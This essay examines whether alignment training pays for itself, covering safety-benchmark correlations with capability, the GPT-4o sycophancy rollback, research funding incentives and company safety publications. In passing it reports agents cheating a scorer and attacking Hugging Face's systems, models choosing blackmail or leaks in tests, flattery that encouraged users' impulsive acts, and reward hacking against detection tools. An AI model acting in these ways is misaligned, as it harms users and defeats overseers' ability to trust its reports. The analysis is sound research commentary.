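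Process supervision is the main exception, because it beat a method that developers actually use. But it did so when used to choose among solutions, and DeepSeek got better results from training on final answers than from trying to reward the steps. Only one result here shows that training a working assistant to refuse improved its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues reported it for SafeChain, and Huang and colleagues could not reproduce it.

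## Is what makes a model more useful the same as what makes it safe?

The clearest gains from alignment training come from getting models to answer what people ask. Advocates often infer from these gains that safety improves the product. RLHF makes this inference easy because it trains several qualities at once. A labeler may prefer an answer because it is clearer, more accurate, more polite or less dangerous, and the reward model combines these reasons into one score. If the resulting model sells well, no one can tell from the sales which of those qualities customers were paying for.

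### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one package

One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* described GPT-4's training as a mixture of two lessons. Learning to answer requests makes a model more useful and arguably more dangerous, because some requests are dangerous. Learning to refuse the dangerous ones makes it less dangerous and perhaps slightly less useful. The combined training can then have a large negative tax even though learning to refuse has a positive one. In the earlier invented example, helpfulness training added 35 points of usefulness and harmlessness training took away 3.

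The commenter who suggested telling raters to ignore harm, and expected no loss of capability, was making the same objection. The commenter allowed that safety might add no work to development, because raters with no special instructions will probably reward both help and good behaviour, and separating them takes extra work. But the finished model still refuses things, which users often complain about. The commenter also gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have it check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether it will work, so the ethical check has a small alignment tax.

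AE Studio accepted that a technique has no inherent negative tax if developers can use it for either alignment or capability. This concession seems to apply even to RLHF, AE Studio's main example.

A harsher critic in the same discussion argued that RLHF makes alignment worse because it trains models to avoid only the actions people can recognise as bad, which hides the remaining problems. AE Studio replied that without such techniques, current models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. Refusing such requests does make models safer, but it is not what made ChatGPT popular.

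### What safety tests measure

Usefulness and safety may be easy to confuse in testing as well as in training. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much common safety tests measure beyond general capability. They worried that if a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress in safety.

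They began by building a general capability score from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, which they gave to 26 chat models. They rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the variance was 1. Then they took a weighted sum:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and they spread the models' combined scores out as much as possible. The combined score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

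Next they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%.

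For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with every test scored so that a higher number means a safer model:

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people, or AI judges standing in for them, prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
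| Answers that users vote for | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising superhuman AI | GPQA and QuALITY | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
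| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for making weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety tests it examined correlated highly with capability. Those tests cover much of what OpenAI and Anthropic counted as successful alignment, such as giving answers that people prefer and telling fewer falsehoods. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, although nobody had trained them to act as assistants. On the other tests, which are closer to what most people mean by safety, more capable models often did worse.

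The WMDP result is less informative than its size suggests. A model scores well on that test by not knowing about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, so a knowledgeable model will do badly almost by definition. The sycophancy result is more informative, because the more capable models agreed with their users more often even though nothing in the definition of capability requires it.

Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation with capability, and that researchers design tests that a model cannot pass merely by being more capable. They also said developers should claim progress in safety only if they have improved it by more than greater capability alone would have.

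*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the paper, recommends that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. It also describes an ideal training technique as one that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability. This is close to what AE Studio hopes for, but adamk, Ren and colleagues want researchers to measure whether a technique has done this. They found that existing techniques mostly had not done so for sycophancy, jailbreaks or dangerous knowledge.

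### Problems with the correlations

A commenter on the post objected that these correlations describe the models people happened to build. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. If developers started removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the WMDP correlation could become positive although the test had not changed. Someone could also lower a test's correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training. Adamk agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not hold for future models, but thought they were a practical place to start.

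Another commenter pointed out that correlation doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If all models score between 50 and 51 on a safety test, their ranking might match their capability ranking perfectly, but no company could advertise a large gain in safety. Adamk agreed that the variation in scores mattered too.

The results are also hard to use against AE Studio because, if alignment techniques made models more capable, as AE Studio says, we would expect a high correlation. The correlations with training compute are more informative, because alignment research does not increase the compute that went into a base model. Compute had a correlation of 79.8% with MT-Bench and 83.1% with TruthfulQA, about the same as capability did. This suggests that most of the improvement on these tests came from scale, but it doesn't settle the matter, because developers may have given their largest models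 more alignment training as well.

### Newer models

Later studies with other tests mostly find little relationship between capability and safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured their knowledge with two exams. Models with higher exam scores were better at completing simulated retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between exam scores and avoiding such behaviour).

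When Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16, though the new estimate was too uncertain to rule out the original figure. Two of their safety tests had also seemed to conflict across seven models (−0.64), but were almost unrelated across 18 (+0.02). These changes are a reason for caution about any result from a couple of dozen models, including those of Ren and colleagues.

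Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies could have similar exam scores but very different safety scores. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Developers evidently have considerable room to make a model safer or less safe at a given level of capability.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests the link between user preference and safety more directly. It measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as biology, chemistry and hacking, and compares this with their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users vote for the answers they prefer. The correlation between rating and safety was only about 0.10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest tendencies towards dangerous behaviour, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet behaved more safely than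 most of the models rated above it.

Comparing models from the same company removes some of the differences in how developers train them. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about applying human rights to people's lives, scores capability and avoiding harm separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. These small differences in safety count against both the idea that safety follows capability and the idea that capability makes models much less safe.

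The choice of safety measure can produce a positive or negative correlation between capability and safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. But half of the score measured how little the model knew about hazardous biology, and the other half measured how often it refused harmful requests. If a model's accuracy on both knowledge tests rises from 60% to 80% and its refusal rate stays the same, its safety score falls by 10 points. When the researchers plotted dangerous knowledge against refusals, the two seemed independent.

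According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers have begun to count helpfulness as part of a safe answer, for example by expecting a model to explain why it can't do what the user asked. This makes sense for a product, since a bare refusal doesn't help the user, but it means that a more helpful model will score as safer partly by definition.

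Wang and colleagues found an example of the opposite mistake in R-Judge, a test in which models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, above five of the 21 models, though it couldn't tell dangerous agents from harmless ones.

### AE Studio's ten papers

The same confusion affects the evidence that AE Studio put before policymakers. In *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, it listed ten papers as recent examples of alignment giving a competitive advantage. Going by AE Studio's own summaries, they measured these things:

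| What improved | Papers |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness, along with helpfulness and other qualities | *Aligner*; *Multi-Objective RLHF* |
| People's and GPT-4's preference for a model's criticism of other models' answers | *Shepherd* |
| Accuracy in mathematics, common sense or planning | *Zero-Shot Verification-Guided Chain of Thought*; a paper on training models to criticise wrong solutions; *Step-KTO*; *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* |
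| Factual accuracy when answering from retrieved documents | *RAG-Reward* |
| Precision in steering what a model writes | *Feature Guided Activation Additions* |
| The balance between alignment and the capability that RLHF removes | *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* |

Half of the papers are therefore about getting more answers right. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, for example, has a model generate many solutions to a planning problem, then combine and refine the best ones. AE Studio describes this as "aligning the inference process itself". By that description, any method that makes a model better at its task could count as alignment. Ren and colleagues had already complained in 2024 that researchers increasingly used "scalable oversight", a term for supervising AI that surpasses its supervisors, to mean giving feedback on reasoning and improving math scores.

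Only two of the summaries mention harmlessness, and neither shows that it made a model more capable. *Aligner* trains a small model to correct a larger one's answers, which makes them more helpful, harmless and honest, but the correction could have improved all three qualities without any of them helping the others. *Multi-Objective RLHF* produces a range of models that balance goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour differently. AE Studio's summary presents this as a way to avoid sacrificing one goal for another, but also calls the models Pareto-optimal, which means that none can do better on one goal without doing worse on another. A range of such models is needed only if no single model is best on every goal.

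*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* is an odd choice for the list, because Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced capability and used model merging to make the loss smaller. A smaller loss is good for safety, since more companies will adopt alignment methods, but the model still loses some capability.

The list supports the more modest claim that researchers who want models to check their work or accept correction often find methods that improve performance. By AE Studio's descriptions, most of the ten papers did not measure whether those methods also make a model less likely to do harm.

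### "Product development in disguise"

In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), Jessica Dai accepted that alignment training makes better products but drew the opposite conclusion from AE Studio's. She argued that companies' financial interests often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". She wrote that RLHF is almost perfectly suited to building something people will buy, and compared it to the focus groups companies have long used to design and market products.

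One of Dai's two main reasons for doubting that this work would prevent catastrophe concerns whose values the training serves. A company can choose helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as goals for a chatbot and average people's judgements of them. It is much harder to decide which values would prevent disaster, or what to do when people disagree. Training a model to follow users' intent also does nothing about users whose intent is bad. And companies have a reason to minimise restrictions, because they want their models to suit as many customers as possible.

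Her other reason is that a reward based on people's reactions may only teach a model to sound good. She quoted one of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude, which is to choose the response that "implies that the AI system only has desires for the good of humanity", but a response can imply this without it being true. She also asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both described her as shy and studious, with demanding parents, though neither used an offensive word.

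Two answers about a fictional student are weak evidence of what models have learned, and a company's motive is a poor guide to whether its work succeeds. Car makers use safety to sell cars, for example, and seat belts still save lives. Dai did not say that alignment methods could never help with concrete harms, or that people should stop working on them. But her argument does show that commercial success isn't evidence of safety, because a company would have developed RLHF for its product even if RLHF did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

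### Flattery that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that behaviour meant to win users' approval can be unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this unsafe as well as unpleasant, since many people had begun asking ChatGPT for very personal advice.

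OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in the weights can reverse which answer wins. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If that weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and training will make flattery more common.

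OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' reaction, and later called this decision "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

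An advocate could reply that the flattering model was also a bad product, since OpenAI quickly withdrew it. That is partly right, but the flattery was blatant enough that people complained. A slightly subtler version would have done just as well in the same tests and might have stayed. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that the harm continued after the rollback, and blames GPT-4o for encouraging delusions and suicides. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affects the whole industry and has no easy fix.

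OpenAI's response supports a narrower version of the advocates' case. The company added tests for sycophancy to its checks and said it would delay a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users liked the model. A company that wants people to trust its product for years has some reason to do this. But OpenAI had to overrule its users' immediate approval, which RLHF and similar methods are good at increasing.

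### Agents that pursued the score

A model can also pursue success at a task in unsafe ways. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises when many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

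The agents were capable and persistent, and a successful attack would have raised the scores they were pursuing. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack, but a developer that judged its agents only by their scores would have seen the cheating as an improvement.

Cheating made the agents in this incident less useful as well as unsafe, because they didn't do the exercise they were given. A customer who asked for working software would likewise be unhappy to get a faked test result. Greenblatt also reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Advocates of alignment as a selling point can therefore cite the incident as support, because better-aligned agents would have been more useful to OpenAI. But they can't assume that training for high scores will produce such agents, since the pursuit of a score led to the attack.

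### The case that alignment is a skill

The best argument on the other side starts from the fact that people leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to free up space on a company's server probably wants it to delete old log files and certainly doesn't want it to delete the payroll records. Instructions can't cover every such case, so the agent has to work out what the person means. Doing this well makes the agent both safer and more useful.

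*Alignment and capabilities* uses chess as an example. Programmers intend a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended. Honesty can similarly make a model more useful. A coding assistant that claims to have run tests when it hasn't may waste more of its user's time than one that admits it failed to run them.

These qualities become more valuable as tasks get longer, because users check less of the work and small errors add up. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of misunderstanding what its user wants at each step, and any misunderstanding ruins the result. Its chance of completing a 100-step task correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance of a misunderstanding at each step falls to 0.1%, the chance of success rises to about 90%. A company selling agents would pay a great deal for that improvement, even if it had no interest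 in preventing catastrophe.

*LPS-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence that what makes a model more useful also makes it safer. It tested agents that operate computers, with both harmless and malicious users, and found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. The pattern was clearest for proprietary models, but their developers probably also gave them more safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of understanding instructions. It also excludes attempts in which the agent failed to carry out the task. Some capable models still acted on unchecked assumptions or let a malicious user talk them into harmful steps. *LPS-Bench* concludes that capability provides only part of the safety such agents need.

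Some optimists expect good intentions to last as well. *Alignment will happen by default* observes that as developers have trained models harder, the models have become smarter while remaining "really nice and somewhat naive". A commenter on AE Studio's 2024 post offered a reason to expect this. Human writing is full of information about what people value, so a model can learn it without doing anything in the real world, whereas acting competently in the world is much harder to learn. On this account, a model will understand and adopt human values before it is capable enough to be dangerous.

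The weak point in this argument is the step from understanding what people want to adopting it as a goal, since a fraudster also needs to know what the victim wants. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models knew more about ethics (a correlation of 82.2%) but behaved less ethically in adventure games (−49.9%). They suggested that knowledge of ethics increases with capability but the tendency to act on it may not, and warned that researchers should measure this for each test rather than assume it.

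Skill at following intent also protects against only some dangers. It should prevent accidents caused by misunderstanding, such as the deleted payroll, but it makes things worse when the user means harm, as OpenAI found when it asked InstructGPT for offensive text. And deception that customers never discover does not make a product harder to sell.

### What would separate the two positions

Both sides can agree that today's models mostly behave well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem unsolved. *A central AI alignment problem* explains how both could be true with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but once humans became capable enough, they invented condoms. Similarly, an AI might behave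 well only until its capability extends to new situations. More reports of helpful chatbots will not settle this disagreement, but some experiments could.

Researchers could test whether safety training makes a model more useful by training two copies on the same examples of helpfulness, then training one of them further in honesty and harmlessness. If the extra training helps, that copy should complete more tasks, even when graders consider only task completion. Anthropic's 2022 experiment came close to this test, and its crowdworkers found the model trained only for helpfulness more helpful. But they were judging conversations, and the case for alignment as a skill is strongest for long tasks, where one hidden mistake or false report can spoil days of work. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on long tasks.

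The reverse experiment would start from an aligned model and train it to pursue harmful goals. If alignment is part of what makes the model capable, its scores should fall, and by more than those of a copy given the same amount of training towards a harmless but unfamiliar goal. The comparison is needed because any new training can damage old skills. Leike has remarked that one could easily make an evil Claude just as smart, which implies that the harmful training would not lower the model's scores.

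A third experiment would give successive models in one family the same safety training, then set them tasks where cheating could raise their score. The grader could detect cheating on some of the tasks, and only researchers watching separately could detect it on the rest. If more capable models cheated less on both kinds of task, that would be good evidence that alignment grows with capability. If they cheated less only where the grader could catch them, they would have learned what the grader rewards, and a company selling them might not notice the difference until it caused problems.

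## Does the argument steer safety research toward what sells?

AE Studio wants governments to fund alignment research that companies would profit from, but if the research repays its cost, it is less clear why anyone but the companies should pay for it. Researchers and funders who accept the argument may also move towards work with a commercial use and leave the rest undone.

### What a grant changes

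Public and charitable money is limited, so funders should care about the difference a grant makes. A company that expects a technique to earn more than it costs has a reason to develop it anyway, so a grant for it would mostly save the company money. Safety work that earns nothing will probably go undone unless an outsider funds it. So if two projects would make AI safer by the same amount, a funder who cares about safety should choose the unprofitable one. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) similarly warned in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that funders who ignore what companies are likely to study may waste money by duplicating it.

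In an example with invented numbers, a funder has $10 million to give and must choose between two projects, each of which costs $10 million and would add 10 units of safety. One teaches agents to ask before they delete a customer's files, which would bring the company $15 million in extra sales. The other looks for signs that a model is hiding its goals from its developer, and would bring in nothing.

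| Grant | File-deletion project | Hidden-goals project | Safety gained | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes ahead | Doesn't happen | 10 | $5 million |
| To the file-deletion project | Goes ahead | Doesn't happen | 10 | $15 million |
| To the hidden-goals project | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 20 | $5 million |

The grant for the file-deletion project adds $10 million to the company's profit but nothing to safety. Spending the same money on the hidden-goals project instead doubles the gain in safety.

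AE Studio argues that alignment research makes money and that companies need a subsidy to do it. The more convincingly it shows the first, the less companies seem to need the subsidy. Both claims can be true, but only if something stops companies from doing profitable research.

### Why companies might leave profitable work undone

One reason is that the benefits may go to somebody else. Suppose the file-deletion project is still worth $15 million to the industry, but rivals copy it and take $7 million of that. The company that pays for the research would then get back only $8 million of the $10 million it spends, so it doesn't start the project. A grant of slightly more than $2 million would make the project profitable for the company. The funder would get 10 units of safety for about a fifth of what the hidden-goals project costs, and could make four such grants with its $10 million.

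A funder might therefore do the most good by supporting safety research that falls just short of being profitable. Such research is hard to identify, because a company that wants a grant has a strong incentive to say its project would lose money without one.

Companies may also not know which methods pay. And a funder has to consider whether anyone will use the results, because research makes AI safer only if developers adopt it. A rough formula takes account of both:

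safety added by a grant = S × (1 − p) × a

S is the project's safety value if every developer uses the result, p is the chance that a company would have done the work anyway, and a is the share of the industry that adopts the result. In the table, p was 1 for the file-deletion project and 0 for the hidden-goals project, and a was 1 for both.

Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that some company would notice the file-deletion project and do it without a grant, but that every company would then copy it because it sells. A grant adds 10 × 0.4 × 1, or 4 units. The hidden-goals project has a 5% chance of going ahead without a grant, and only a fifth of the industry would use it. A grant for it adds 10 × 0.95 × 0.2, or 1.9 units, so with these numbers the profitable project is the better one to fund.

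Adoption is AE Studio's best answer to the economic objection, and it fits what the company has said about incentives since 2024. But S has to measure the safety of what companies adopt, so it shrinks if they adopt only the part of a technique that sells.

The history of RLHF gives this answer some support. When Christiano and colleagues published their work on human preferences in 2017, OpenAI was still a nonprofit funded by donations, and the method took almost five years to reach customers. A company that wanted a return within a year would have had little reason to fund the work. Christiano thought that someone was certain to develop RLHF eventually, so the early funding may have brought it forward by a few years.

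AE Studio also argues, in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, that early investment will bring down the cost of alignment methods, as it did for solar panels. That is plausible for running costs, such as the extra computing power that filters use every time a model answers, because engineers tend to make these cheaper at scale. It is less plausible for the cost of finding a technique that doesn't exist yet, since manufacturers already had a working solar panel when they began to make it cheaper.

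### Alignment windfalls

The most developed reply to the objection came in 2024 from Elicit, a company that makes an AI assistant for researchers. Elicit defines an *alignment windfall* as an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI and also improve the company's finances within 3 to 12 months. It defines an *alignment tax* as one that helps with alignment but hurts the company's finances over that period.

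Under these definitions, the test is whether a technique pays off financially for the company within a set time, so a technique can be a windfall without making a model more capable. RLHF would have counted as a tax in 2017 and a windfall by 2022, even though the market for it had changed more than the method.

Elicit argues that companies look for the most profitable options they know about, but know only a few. Start-ups plan a month or two ahead, and a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. University researchers are free to try unproven ideas and publish them, but often lack the computing power. Outsiders can therefore reduce risk by discovering windfalls and publicizing them. They can also create windfalls, for example through regulation that makes careless methods more expensive, or by persuading customers and job applicants to prefer safer companies.

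RLHF is one of Elicit's three main examples. Elicit cites Nathan Labenz, who tested an early, purely helpful version of GPT-4. When he asked it how to slow down AI progress, it at one point suggested assassinating people. Elicit argues that this version would have been a liability for OpenAI and that further training made it fit to sell. This comparison is unusually demanding because it starts from an assistant that already answered questions, whereas most claims about RLHF start from a base model. However, the gain here is in avoiding a scandal rather than in capability.

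Another example is interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, because a company that sells interpretability tools has a reason to make them accurate. The last is *factored cognition*, breaking a hard problem into small steps that people can check. Elicit's product works this way. When a researcher asks whether a drug works, it roughly follows the procedure of a systematic review, with separate steps for tasks such as finding studies and extracting their results. The user can see where an answer came from, which matters to people who stake their reputations on that answer. Elicit says that for its customers, building a valuable product and building a transparent one are the same job.

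This is a convincing account of Elicit's market, where customers know that a wrong answer has serious consequences. People who want a quick reply or companionship may not pay extra to see the steps behind an answer. Elicit also has an interest in the conclusion, since it describes its own product as the best windfall available.

Elicit describes start-ups as an efficient way to search for money-making ideas, because thousands try different things and most fail. This also creates some tension in the argument, since start-ups that search so well should find most windfalls without help. The point about secrecy still holds, because a method that one company finds and hides makes only that company's models safer. Public money could do some good by paying for results that everyone can read, even when a company already has them.

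### What companies publish about safety

The best evidence on what companies choose to study is a survey by Delaney and colleagues. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a large collection of research papers, for technical work on building safe AI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best-fitting category. They also judged how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, affect its dealings with regulators, or make its products more useful.

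| Research area | Papers | Likely effect on products, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | Much more helpful systems |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, but could be significant |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly, sometimes with lower peak performance |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | May teach developers how to make models more capable |
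| Reducing the tendency to seek power | 3 | Could significantly limit capability |
| Honesty | 3 | Much more reliable systems |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 | Unlikely to help soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | None, apart from wider use of less risky systems |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Valuable as agents spread |
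| Control (containing models that may be misaligned) | 0 | None, apart from making more models safe enough to use |

By a rough count, 72 of the 80 papers were in areas where the work could improve products, and the other eight were in areas where it probably wouldn't. One would expect this split if companies do the safety research that is profitable and neglect the rest.

However, paper counts don't show how much companies spent or why. Better human feedback may have attracted the most work because researchers already knew how to make progress on it. The category also includes debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and other ideas that were years from any use in a product. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, but Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect its history and values more than commercial incentives. Honesty has an obvious commercial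 use, but only three papers were about it.

Companies may have done some of the missing research without publishing it. They have a reason to hide findings that would help competitors, so more of their safety work may be commercially useful than their publications suggest. They may also hide work on robustness, because publishing a defence can help attackers.

The survey found that companies may have an incentive to avoid one area of research, model organisms. This research has shown, for example, that a model trained to deceive will generally keep deceiving after standard safety training. Publishing such a result may encourage new regulation and make it harder for a company to defend itself in court, since a jury could decide that the company knew its product might be unsafe. The hidden-goals project in the invented example earned nothing, but this work could lose a company money even if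 someone else paid for it. Anthropic's researchers pioneered it anyway, so incentives don't fully determine what companies study.

Delaney and colleagues concluded that work on model organisms, safe interaction between AI systems, and safety by design may progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. The British government was already putting £59 million into a version of safety by design that aims to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below some limit.

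They also recommended outside money for safety evaluations, although companies already do plenty of those. A company that writes its own evaluations has a reason to make them easy, and a contractor that hopes to be hired again may do the same. So the rule that outsiders should fund only what companies neglect is too simple, because the public sometimes needs research from people who don't profit from the answer.

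The sample is more than two years old, and control, at least, has since become more attractive to companies. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed full use of a model by its own staff while it strengthened its monitoring and controls, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This resembles the kind of work on which Delaney and colleagues found no papers. They had expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising, which suggests that grants can also work by funding outside research that leads companies to pay for such work themselves later.

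### Selling a look inside the model

Interpretability is a good test case for whether safety research stays useful for safety once someone sells it. Start-ups such as Goodfire offer it to developers as a way to understand and improve their models. The commercial logic is that a model is hard to improve if you don't understand it.

Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside a medium-sized language model that corresponded to ideas such as deception, unsafe code and the pursuit of power. Turning a pattern up or down changed the model's behaviour. This method might help with both safety and capability, since a developer could use it to look for hidden deception or to get better code. Delaney and colleagues note that the researchers themselves said they had only made it plausible that the method would improve safety.

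Training a model against a detection tool can make the tool less useful for inspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool detects the pattern for deception in 100 of a model's 1,000 answers. If the developer uses the tool only for inspection, it has 100 answers to investigate. If it trains the model to set off the tool less often, the number may fall to five. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the tool doesn't detect. The second outcome would be reward hacking, with the tool in place of a human judge. A customer who wants a better-behaved chatbot might be satisfied either way.

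A careful developer could train with one tool and keep another only for checking. But that costs extra and doesn't improve the product in ways customers can see, so market pressure would lead developers to skip this sort of precaution.

### Could a government tell the difference?

A commenter asked AE Studio whether a government could spot capability work relabelled as safety research. The question was reasonable, because Delaney and colleagues think that no clear boundary separates the two and that some work is both.

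For each application, a government would have to judge whether the research makes AI safer and whether the company would have done it anyway. Ren and colleagues' work on safetywashing offers some help with the first question, because officials could ask for an improvement beyond what greater capability alone would bring. But their method doesn't show what the company would have done without the money, and officials would have to rely on the applicants for that information.

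A government could avoid part of the problem by funding research outside the companies and requiring its publication. It could also favour areas companies have little reason to enter, such as model organisms, where a false label would be less convincing. AE Studio's proposal to reserve computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research does roughly the opposite, because it steers public resources towards the projects companies are most likely to fund themselves.

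### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A company shows some of its priorities when safety research needs resources that product teams also want. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team, which was meant to work out how to align AI far more capable than people. In one early project, the team had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons did in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

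The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by that date. If the company's supply later grew fourfold, the same amount would be 5% of the total.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year plan. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. He then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

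The team was working on systems that didn't exist yet, so nobody should have expected it to improve ChatGPT within a year. It might also have survived if OpenAI's leaders hadn't fallen out badly in late 2023, when Sutskever and three other board members removed Altman. The episode therefore doesn't show that alignment research is unprofitable, but it does count against relying on the market for this kind of work. A research programme whose results may be needed in five years is easy to postpone when a product needs the same chips today, even after a public promise. Leike's move shows that a rival company was willing to pay for the research that OpenAI had stopped supporting, so companies differ in how much of it they will do.

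### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a decision that looked more expensive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and described the company's voluntary measures. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

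The company had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Amodei called these and similar decisions "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", according to CyberScoop. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company has already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

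Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This seems to be evidence against the middle version of the advocates' claim, that alignment research as a whole repays its cost, because Anthropic would have had nothing to give up if careful development always paid.

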